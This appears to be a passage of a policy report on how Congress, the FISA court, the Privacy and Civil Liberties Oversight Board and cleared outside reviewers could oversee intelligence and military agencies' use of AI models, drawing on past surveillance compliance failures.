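The argument for closed oversight is that officials will speak more openly to people who keep secrets and control their budgets. Members can object before a programme causes harm, without revealing to an adversary that it exists. If every disagreement became public, agencies would have more reason to tell the committees as little as possible.

Secret pressure has sometimes worked. In 2011 Wyden and Senator Mark Udall pressed officials for evidence that the secret bulk collection of Americans' email records was useful. According to the two senators, the officials could not provide any, and the NSA closed the programme that year. The public did not learn of this until 2013. Such successes are probably undercounted, because a committee that stops a bad idea in secret usually can't take credit for it.

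Members can also make useful facts public without exposing an operation. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in an unclassified memorandum that it bought location data from commercial brokers. Its staff had received permission to search the data on devices in the United States five times in two and a half years, and the agency did not think it needed a warrant. The public learned from the memorandum how often the agency used a sensitive power and how its lawyers read the law, though someone would still have to check the agency's count. A similar count for a language model would reveal very little about sources or targets.

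### AI provisions already in law

Three sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, bear on what the committees can learn about AI.

Section 1061 covers waivers of the review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. The department must send the congressional defence committees an unclassified notice, which may have a classified annex (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The section does not require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected, so the committees could lose track of an old waiver. Earlier defence acts require yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The committees should therefore know whether the department has revised the directive since President Trump's June memorandum, even if the public doesn't.

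Section 1533 requires a team of department officials to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a model that 40 analysts use to profile Americans would not count. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, which gives them regular chances to ask about smaller systems.

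Section 6602 also requires the intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" and "appropriateness" of their AI systems, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. This could produce records that an intelligence committee would want to see. But lawfulness is a weaker test than most companies' restrictions, and each agency tracks its own systems.

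As the two commentaries describe these three sections, none requires an agency to log what users ask a model or to tell Congress when someone breaks a usage restriction.

### The defence act for 2027

Stronger rules may come with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, but it had not passed by mid-November 2026. The House approved its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, an attempt to bring the armed services committee's version to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to POGO, a group that monitors government. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers opposed the bill because of the war in Iran; the dispute had little to do with AI. The House and Senate texts were still separate on 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense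 Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. On 17 November, a former congressman was still urging Congress to pass the act (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

The Senate committee's text goes furthest on the two restrictions Anthropic had defended. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. It would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An amendment from Senator Mark Kelly would write Directive 3000.09 into law, as Small Wars Journal reported, so the department could no longer weaken it on its own. But the text doesn't settle what happens to the directive's waivers.

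The House text gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. Both versions contain provisions on reporting AI incidents within the department, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Senate's separate intelligence bill, which left committee in May, would provide "enhanced oversight" of AI in lethal targeting, according to Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

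Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed a more specific limit in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 23 June. It would deny funds for any AI system used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act or the department's own privacy directive. The warrant test could leave out purchased location data, for which the Defense Intelligence Agency has said it needs no warrant.

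Foushee's amendment also requires a report to Congress on the risks of advanced AI, a public summary within 30 days of that report, and a yearly certification from the secretary. The secretary would only have to certify that the prohibitions "remain appropriately calibrated to current risk", not that the department has obeyed them. The department could therefore send Congress the certification every year without anyone examining any prompts.

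### Two Senate bills on logs and incidents

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff introduced separate bills in June 2026. Both went to the Armed Services Committee, and neither is law.

Gillibrand's S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require logs, record retention and continuous monitoring for "high-consequence" AI, which includes support for lethal targeting and the analysis of individuals in the United States. A senior official would have to approve such an application in writing. The department would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The committees would not automatically hear about each new system or operation within a category already in use.

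The bill is unusually precise about surveillance. It would forbid the department to use AI to track an American in the United States, map their contacts, give them a risk score or compile a dossier on them, with exceptions for purposes such as cybersecurity and specific threats to the military. An auditor could search a log for those actions much more easily than for "mass surveillance".

The incident reports in Gillibrand's bill are less useful for checking usage restrictions. A company that supplies a frontier model, defined as a large model the secretary designates as important to national security, would have 72 hours to report theft, foreign intrusion or tampering, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. But the list of incidents mostly covers attacks on the model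 and the model's own behaviour, so an analyst who deliberately used a working model for a forbidden purpose would not clearly trigger a report unless the secretary decided that the case needed one. The supplier also couldn't report incidents it can't see. Its reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic.

Schiff's S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require AI systems that recommend or engage targets to keep records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. The bill also calls for secure logging and protection against tampering. Twice a year, the secretary would report to the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees on critical incidents and any fielded system he could not certify as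 compliant. About a year after the bill became law, he would also have to attest in writing whether each weapon system then in use complied.

Schiff's bill also forbids using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking the location of anyone in the United States, including with purchased data, unless a court order or other law authorises it. The word "outcome" would close the gap that "intentionally" leaves in OpenAI's contract. But a later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from these prohibitions, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers an AI agent searching location records on its own. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the bill elsewhere applies the prohibitions to intelligence analysis, but the text would need correcting.

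| Measure | Status | Records of use | Incident reports | Notice to committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 | Law | None | None | Each weapons waiver, within 30 days |
| Section 1533 | Law | None described | None described | Briefing within 30 days of each milestone |
| Section 6602 | Law | Agencies track lawfulness, safety and other qualities | None described | None described |
| Foushee amendment | Proposed | None | None | Risk report, then a yearly certification of the bans' scope |
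| S.4656 | Introduced | Logs for high-consequence uses | From suppliers, within 72 hours or seven days | New categories of use, and incidents |
| S.4697 | Introduced | Targeting data and operators' actions | From the secretary, twice a year | Non-compliant systems, and a written attestation |

Neither Senate bill assigns an auditor from outside the department to test the logs. A committee would have to send its own staff, or ask an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office.

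### What a committee could certify

A committee could easily check some restrictions. For example, its staff could see whether the NSA is on OpenAI's list of account holders, and the committee could publish the answer in one sentence.

A promise not to conduct mass surveillance is much harder to certify. Four staff members each reading 30 hours a week would need about seven weeks to get through 10,000 of the million sessions in the earlier example, and would probably miss all 50 violations. The committee could honestly report what its staff had checked, but it could not certify that no violation had occurred.

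The wording matters because a true statement can still mislead. In June 2012, the Senate Intelligence Committee said in a report on a large NSA surveillance programme that four years of oversight had not identified a single wilful violation of the law. Eight months earlier, the FISA court had secretly ruled that part of the programme was unconstitutional. Both can be true because officials can violate the Constitution without meaning to, but a reader of the report would not have known about the court's ruling.

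A certificate would be more convincing if the chair and the senior member of the other party both signed it. A senator from the president's party may want to protect the administration, while an opponent has a motive to expose a breach. If both say they chose the sample, read the legal opinions and found no breach, the public has better grounds for trust than the agency's word. Their agreement would mean less if the agency had shown both of them the same incomplete log.

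### What members may disclose

A member can ask the executive branch to declassify a fact. Wyden did this in July 2012, and officials allowed him to say that the FISA court had at least once found some surveillance unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The court's opinion stayed secret for another year.

Each chamber also has a procedure for releasing classified information without the president's agreement. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose material if it believes disclosure would serve the public interest. If the president objects in writing within five days, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate. The Senate has apparently never overruled a president this way. For the CIA study, the committee instead asked the executive branch to declassify the summary, which gave the CIA a large say in what the public could read.

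The House Intelligence Committee used its own procedure in 2018 to release a memorandum by its Republican members about the surveillance of Carter Page, and President Trump did not object. Democrats called the memorandum misleading, and the committee released their reply three weeks later. A majority that controls the release can choose which facts come out first, so a disclosure about a company's restriction might reflect the majority's opinion of the company.

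Many members of Congress don't use the full protection the Constitution gives them as individuals. Under the Speech or Debate Clause, nobody can prosecute or sue a member for what they say during legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed much of the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected him and an aide who helped him with the meeting, but did not protect their arrangement with a private publisher. The clause generally doesn't cover press releases or interviews either.

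A senator who learned that an agency had broken a usage restriction could therefore announce it on the Senate floor without risking prison. The Senate could still censure or expel the senator, or remove them from the committee that gave them access to the information. The agency might also tell the remaining members less. Wyden could have used this protection to correct Clapper in 2013, but he kept to the Senate's rules.

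## Secret courts and the record of the FISA court

Unlike a congressional committee or an inspector general, a judge can order an agency to stop an activity. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, has had this power over part of American surveillance since 1978. It works in secret, usually hears only the government's side, and relies on the government to report its own violations. A court for AI use on classified networks would probably face the same conditions, and the FISA court's declassified opinions are an unusually detailed record of what happens under them.

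### How the court works

The chief justice picks eleven federal district judges to serve on the court, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the intelligence agencies' yearly account of how they use their surveillance powers. A separate court of three judges hears appeals.

The FBI needs an individual order to wiretap one person. The application identifies or describes the target, gives a sworn account of the facts, and proposes how long the surveillance will last and how the FBI will limit what it collects about Americans. The attorney general approves the application before it goes to a judge. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone or account in question. Nobody represents the target. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders based on probable cause, covering an estimated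 606 targets, 49 of them Americans.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let the court approve a whole programme for up to a year. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they wanted, such as information about terrorism. The NSA could then target foreigners abroad without asking a judge about each one, and American communications companies had to hand over the targets' messages. An estimated 349,823 people or groups were targets in 2025, and the agencies also get the messages that people in the United States send them.

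The FISA court reviews three sets of rules meant to protect Americans. Targeting procedures limit whom the NSA may target. Minimisation procedures limit how long agencies keep Americans' data and whom they share it with. Querying procedures govern searches of stored messages, and normally allow a search only if it is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

When someone breaks these rules, the Justice Department files a compliance notice with the court. The judge can demand an explanation, impose conditions or refuse to renew the programme. But the court has no investigators to look for violations that nobody has reported. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told The Washington Post in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance".

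Since 2015 the court has also had a panel of cleared outside lawyers, called amici curiae, to draw on. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. For the yearly review in March 2025 the court appointed two. The judge chose the questions they had to answer, and they conceded that under the court's earlier rulings the proposed rules satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

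### The phone-records alert list, 2009

In May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The court let analysts search them only with a number for which they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group.

The NSA also compared each day's new records with an alert list of thousands of numbers. In January 2009 NSA staff described the list to Justice Department lawyers, who realised that it broke the court's rule and reported it within a week. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the test, although the NSA had repeatedly told the court that all of them had.

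The court had been approving the programme on a false description for 32 months when it learned of the problem. The agency explained that its staff had thought the rule applied only to searches of stored records, and that no single person had understood the whole system. Walton was not persuaded, and in March 2009 he wrote that the government had "so frequently and systemically violated" the rules that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched, except when a life was in immediate danger. It also had to review the whole system, and it found further violations.

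### Misdescribed collection, 2011

Under Section 702 the NSA took some messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic. The court believed the agency was collecting individual messages to, from or about a target. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA was also collecting bundles of messages, which might include everything in a person's inbox even if only one email mentioned a target. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved the programme in 2008, so the judges had misunderstood the programme for about three years.

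Judge John Bates relied on the NSA to count the wholly domestic messages in the bundles. Its staff read a random sample of 50,440 items out of about 13 million collected in six months. Bates concluded from this that the agency might be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. In October 2011 he ruled that its handling of the bundles violated the surveillance statute and the Fourth Amendment. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme.

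The NSA agreed to separate the riskiest material and keep it for a shorter time, and Bates approved the new rules in November. In 2012 the agency deleted the messages it had taken from the cables under the old rules.

### Improper searches, 2017

The 2011 rules also barred analysts from using an American's name or email address to search the messages taken from cables. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had done this far more often than it had previously reported. The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had found the searches in reviews covering 2015. The ban dated from 2011, so some searches may have gone undetected for up to four years.

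The government had not mentioned these reviews at a hearing earlier that month. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed this omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". She did not renew the programme until April 2017, after the NSA had agreed to stop collecting messages that only mentioned a target. That kind of collection had been the most likely to pick up messages between Americans.

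### FBI queries, 2023

In May 2023 the government released an opinion that Judge Rudolph Contreras had written thirteen months earlier. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the FBI had run more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, people suspected of attacking the Capitol, and crime victims. In one case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

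Those reviewers, who audit FBI field offices, had found most of the problems. Contreras wrote of "persistent and widespread violations" but still renewed the programme, partly because the FBI had begun to change its systems. The court had known about the problem for years. Blakeway-Phillips (2025), summarising a later ruling, recounts that large-scale searches without suspicion had contributed to the court's 2018 finding that the rules were deficient.

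### The 2024 reforms and the filter tools

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 and wrote many of the FBI's own reforms into law. FBI staff must now opt in to including Section 702 data in a search, write down why they are searching for an American, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms in the act and credits it with addressing the FBI's "poor record of compliance".

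The FBI's reported searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. These figures count unique search terms, so an agent who searches for the same email address 40 times adds only one to the total.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 18 March 2025 covers audits of 19,364 searches in 17 FBI field divisions. Auditors found that 171 searches, or 0.9%, broke the rules, down from 4.2% in the audits the court had discussed a year earlier. One division accounted for 46 of the 171.

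But the audits missed a whole category of searches. An FBI system had an "advanced filter function" that listed everyone who had communicated with a target and let the user select one person and read that person's messages. The FBI had treated this as sorting results it already had. After the court ordered further reports on the function, the Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that each selection was a new search. The department had no historical data to check whether those searches had been proper, and the FBI switched the tool off. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says nobody had counted or tracked them. The official count for 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

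The same opinion describes a simple, long-lasting technical fault. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting old emails and chats, so it wrongly kept 72,391,011 items, some of them from Section 702. The fault did not require any employee to break a rule, and an auditor reading search logs would not have found it.

### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

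On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year in an opinion the government still has not published. The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages. vpnlab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the tools let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. If this is right, the problem the court described in 2025 extended beyond one FBI system, and the 2025 counts may also be too low.

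Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the opinion describes "serious abuses". He also wrote that a category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why. Wyden has read the opinion, but he opposes renewing the law without major changes, and the public can't yet check his description.

The 2024 act set a 180-day deadline for reviewing significant opinions for release. The government published the March 2025 opinion two days before its deadline. The deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September, and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the opinion had not been released. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration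 is breaking the law. The opinion was still secret on 4 December, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Missing the deadline has not automatically affected the surveillance the opinion approved.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Congress had extended it twice past its April expiry date, the second time for 45 days by a House vote of 261 to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026), but the House then failed to pass another extension. Collection continues because orders already in force remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives their expiry date as 17 March 2027.

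If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target. The court dealt with 606 such targets in 2025 and could not handle 350,000, many of which would not qualify as agents of a foreign power anyway.

### What self-reporting achieved

Critics of the court can point out that its judges did not discover any of these problems themselves. The judges approved surveillance in 2007, 2010 and 2015 without knowing that the government was breaking the rules or misdescribing the programme, so their approvals were not proof of compliance.

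Defenders can reply that people inside the government found and reported the problems, and that the court's response changed what the agencies did. For six months the NSA could not search phone records freely. It also deleted data it had collected and gave up one kind of collection. In the case of the FBI's filter, the court's demand for reports probably helped force an answer to a question the FBI had not asked itself.

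The record supports both arguments, but they concern different things. Self-reporting, backed by a judge who can refuse a renewal, has been fairly good at correcting known violations but much worse at showing that there are no others. The people who found the violations were usually government lawyers, auditors or an inspector general, not the analysts doing the searches, so the court depends heavily on how well those offices do their work. Their coverage also has gaps, since an audit that finds errors in 0.9% of recorded searches doesn't cover the use of a tool that leaves no record.

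### The approval rate

From 1979 to 2012 the government made about 34,000 applications to the court, which rejected 11. Critics often cite these figures to argue that the court approves whatever it receives.

The approval figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the court's legal staff read draft applications and raise objections, and the government often rewrites or withdraws a weak request before a judge formally rules. Walton had his staff count such changes for three months in 2013 and found that 24.4% of applications had changed substantively. Judges also approve nearly all wiretap requests in ordinary criminal cases.

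The court sometimes refuses government requests. In January 2025 it rejected an application to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each place it wanted to monitor. In February it rejected a proposed Section 702 certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not adequately protect Americans' information. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April.

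A high approval rate could mean that applications are good or that judges can't tell when they are bad. The inspector general's review of the Carter Page applications gives some support to the second explanation, at least for that case, because the judges approved four applications without knowing what the FBI had left out.

### How "relevant" came to cover every phone call

The court also interprets the law, and for years it did so in secret, so outsiders could not object. The phone-records programme relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records if they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. An ordinary reader would probably take "relevant" records to mean those of a suspect and perhaps of the people the suspect called.

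The government argued that the entire collection was relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among the records, and analysts couldn't find unknown contacts without everyone's records to search. The court had accepted a similar argument about internet records in 2004. In 2006 it approved the phone programme without writing an opinion that explained its reading of "relevant". More than a dozen judges then renewed the programme, about every 90 days. The court first published a full explanation in September 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the programme.

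The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the programme in a federal district court in New York in 2013. The appeals court rejected the government's reading of the statute as "unprecedented and unwarranted" in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk programme the following month. The statute's wording had always been public, but opponents did not know about the secret reading, so the ACLU's challenge came seven years after the FISA court first approved the programme.

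A dispute about searches raises a similar concern. CSIS's *Section 702* defends the programme and notes that the FISA court has ruled four times that searching messages the government already holds is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025 a federal district court disagreed in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a criminal defendant whose lawyers could argue the other side. It was the first court to require a warrant for certain searches about Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case went to appeal, and the district court may be wrong, but its ruling suggests that hearing an opponent can change the result.

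More secret legal interpretations may exist. Senator Wyden says in a letter published by his office that several administrations have relied on one related to Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. An agency could similarly give the word "surveillance" in an AI restriction a secret meaning.

### What the court can't reach

The FISA court has no authority over data that an agency buys. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's phone location history from a phone company, but intelligence agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency don't apply this ruling to data they buy. The NSA's director confirmed in a December 2023 letter to Senator Wyden that the agency buys records of internet traffic, including traffic between two computers in the United States.

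ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which introduced a brief in Anthropic's appeal, warned that AI makes the data agencies buy much more revealing. The brief argued that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. OpenAI's contract restricts some uses of purchased data, but the FISA court can't enforce a contract. An agency could therefore run purchased data through a model without any judge knowing.

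The court also does not approve most surveillance outside the United States, which the agencies conduct under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. The boundary between this surveillance and what the court oversees is not always clear. In the March 2025 opinion, the court described an NSA system that took identifiers chosen under the executive order and used them to search Section 702 data, without confirming that each search met the court's rules. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does. The government argued that NSA policy made the two definitions match in practice, but the judge did not think the evidence fully supported this and demanded more evidence. A language model that searches several databases to answer one question could cross the same boundary many times a day.

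Military targeting is even further from the court's work. In 2010 Anwar al-Awlaki's father sued to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen. Bates, who later wrote the 2011 surveillance opinion, dismissed the case, holding that the father had no standing to sue and that the question was for the president and Congress to decide. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the following year.

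### What a court for AI use would review

An AI court could not approve every prompt. In the earlier example of an agency with a million sessions a month, 50,000 sessions drew on databases about Americans, or about 2,400 each working day. Even at five minutes each, reviewing them would take the judges 200 hours a day. The court would have to approve most uses as programmes and reserve individual orders for the most intrusive requests, such as a dossier on a named American.

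| Decision | Who would apply | What the judge would examine | Who would argue the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly approval of a programme | The agency head, through the Justice Department | The model's tasks and data sources, including purchased data, its logs, and past violations | A permanent office of cleared lawyers and engineers |
| A dossier on a named American | The investigating unit, with a senior official's approval | The facts about that person, and why less intrusive methods would not work | The same office, afterwards if the request is urgent |
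| The meaning of a restriction | The agency or the opposing office | The text, the agency's legal opinions and examples of real use | The other of the two |
| Human approval of targets | The Department of War, after operations | Whether records show that an officer reviewed each target | The same office, with military advisers |

Congress would first have to put the restrictions into law. A judge can't easily supervise a private contract that the department and a company are free to rewrite, and federal courts normally decide legal disputes rather than give general policy advice. The list of banned actions in Senator Gillibrand's bill would give a court fairly precise rules to apply.

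The judge would then have to decide what counts as a search. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign target's contacts, and the model looks up 40 Americans by email address to answer. The analyst typed one question and named no American. If each lookup counts as a search, the agency may need 40 written reasons, but if none does, the model could do what the FBI's filter did on a much larger scale. The yearly application should therefore describe what the software does after an analyst submits a question, and engineers working for the other side should be able to test that description.

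The opposing office would need more power than the FISA court's outside lawyers, who join a case when a judge appoints them and can't appeal a ruling on their own. An office for AI cases could ask for logs, start a case when it found an unapproved use, and appeal. Congress could also attach inspectors to the court, which would bring it closer to the British system, where judicial commissioners work alongside inspectors. Without one of these changes, an AI court would learn about violations only when the agency reported them.

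A model's supplier could also argue the other side, as communications companies sometimes have. Yahoo challenged orders under a forerunner of Section 702, lost in 2008, and could not tell its users about the case for years. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. An AI company in Anthropic's position would have a harder time, because it can't see the prompts, wouldn't know when to object, and depends on the department for business.

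To discourage delays like the one over the March 2026 opinion, an AI court's approval could expire automatically unless the government released the court's interpretation of the restriction within 180 days, with names and methods redacted. Agencies might reasonably object that even a redacted opinion could reveal what a model can do, so the judge could be allowed to grant a short extension after hearing from both sides.

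For weapons, approval in advance would often be too slow, and some judges don't want the job. When members of Congress discussed a court for drone strikes in 2013, James Robertson, a former FISA court judge, argued against it because courts exist to settle disputes between opposing parties. Review after an operation avoids the delay. A judge could compare a sample of strikes with the records of who approved each target, without having to decide whether any strike was wise.

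## Cleared reviewers from outside the agency

Reviewers cleared to read an agency's classified records can work for a public board, an audit firm or the company that supplied a model, rather than for the agency, Congress or a court. These outsiders have sometimes had very good access, and one American board used it to tell the public that a secret programme was illegal. But the government decides who may see classified material, so the organisation under review can often choose or remove its reviewer.

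### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews what the executive branch does to prevent terrorism, and advises Congress and the president. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. The president appoints its five members, with Senate confirmation, to staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law entitles the Board to agencies' records, including classified ones, except those on covert action. Agency heads have no formal power to stop a Board review, whereas the secretary of defense can stop some inquiries by the department's inspector general.

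The Board's authority covers only counterterrorism. It could examine a model that profiles Americans to find terrorists, but probably not one that searches for spies or picks targets in a war with another country. It can recommend changes but can't order them.

The Board's best-known work was its review of the bulk collection of phone records, which the FISA court had approved under its secret reading of "relevant". The Board's first full-time chairman took office in May 2013, days before the press published Edward Snowden's documents, and the review began that summer. Members and staff read classified files, questioned officials and went through the terrorism cases in which the government said the programme had helped.

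In its January 2014 report, the Board said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The Board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them and the statute allowed only the FBI to obtain records. The two dissenting members thought the government's reading was reasonable.

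Readers could compare the majority's legal argument with the dissents, which they could not do while the interpretation was secret. However, the Board began its review only after the leak revealed the programme. It also cannot declassify anything itself. Agencies declassified more than 100 facts at the Board's request for a second report in 2014, on Section 702, but they could have refused.

### The firings of January 2025

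A president can disable the Board by firing its members, without withholding any documents. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump fired them when they did not. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that he also fired a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit that followed. That left one Republican on the Board, which needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, the Board can't formally open a new review or issue a report in its own name.

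In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had handled the phone-records violations on the FISA court, ruled that the firings of LeBlanc and Felten were illegal. He wrote that if the president could remove members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the appeal. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to uphold the Board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

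A victory would not restore the quorum by itself. Felten's term had ended, and the law would have let him stay until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and the remaining Republican would be one member short.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain has one office that does much of the work the United States divides among the FISA court, inspectors general and the Board. Its head, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, is a serving or retired senior judge who leads other judicial commissioners with similar experience. When MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept someone's messages, a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the commissioner can decide up to three working days later.

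The office also employs inspectors who go into the agencies, question staff and examine computer systems. Agencies must give them the records and technical help they need, and must report their own errors. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for a renewable three-year term. Normally only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove him early, so he is much harder to dismiss than members of the American board have proved to be. The prime minister can still cut sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report before publishing it.

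Even with these powers, the office missed a serious failure at MI5. The law requires MI5 to limit who can see and copy material it obtains under warrants, and to delete the material when it no longer needs it. MI5 had lost track of what it was storing on one of its computer systems and who had copied it. Staff had identified the problem by early 2016, but MI5 did not tell the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, until February 2019. Until then, judicial commissioners had approved warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked, and routine inspections had not shown otherwise.

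Fulford sent inspectors to MI5 for a week in March 2019. In April he wrote that the way MI5 had held the data was "undoubtedly unlawful". He approved further warrants only because MI5 had added safeguards. The home secretary gave Parliament a vague account in May. The public learned more in June, when the civil liberties group Liberty obtained documents through a lawsuit.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled on the case in January 2023. It found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019 and that the Home Office had failed to follow up signs of trouble from December 2016. The Tribunal did not cancel any warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

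Like the FISA court, British judges had relied on a false description, and they learned the truth because the agency reported itself, though late. But once Fulford knew, his own inspectors could examine the system within weeks, while the FISA court had to rely on the NSA to review itself. A similar office for AI would need inspectors who look for unlogged use without waiting for the agency to report it. It would also need wider authority, because the commissioner oversees surveillance but not the choice of military targets.

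### Why a clearance is a weak basis for independence

A supplier's staff may understand a model better than any public inspector. OpenAI has said cleared employees will be "in the loop" in its classified deployment, but they can do this work only while the government allows them access.

In 1983 the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State, because of past criminal convictions and a former drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The majority wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision belongs to the executive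 branch unless Congress says otherwise.

Lower courts have applied *Egan* widely. If an agency revoked the clearance of a supplier's reviewer a week after she asked to see prompts, a judge would probably refuse to decide whether she was a security risk. *Egan* does not protect every revocation, and whistleblower law gives some people further protection. In 2025 several district judges blocked Trump's orders suspending clearances at law firms, finding that he was punishing the firms for their clients and lawsuits. But the lawyers had to go to court first, and a reviewer in their position would have no access to the logs while she waited.

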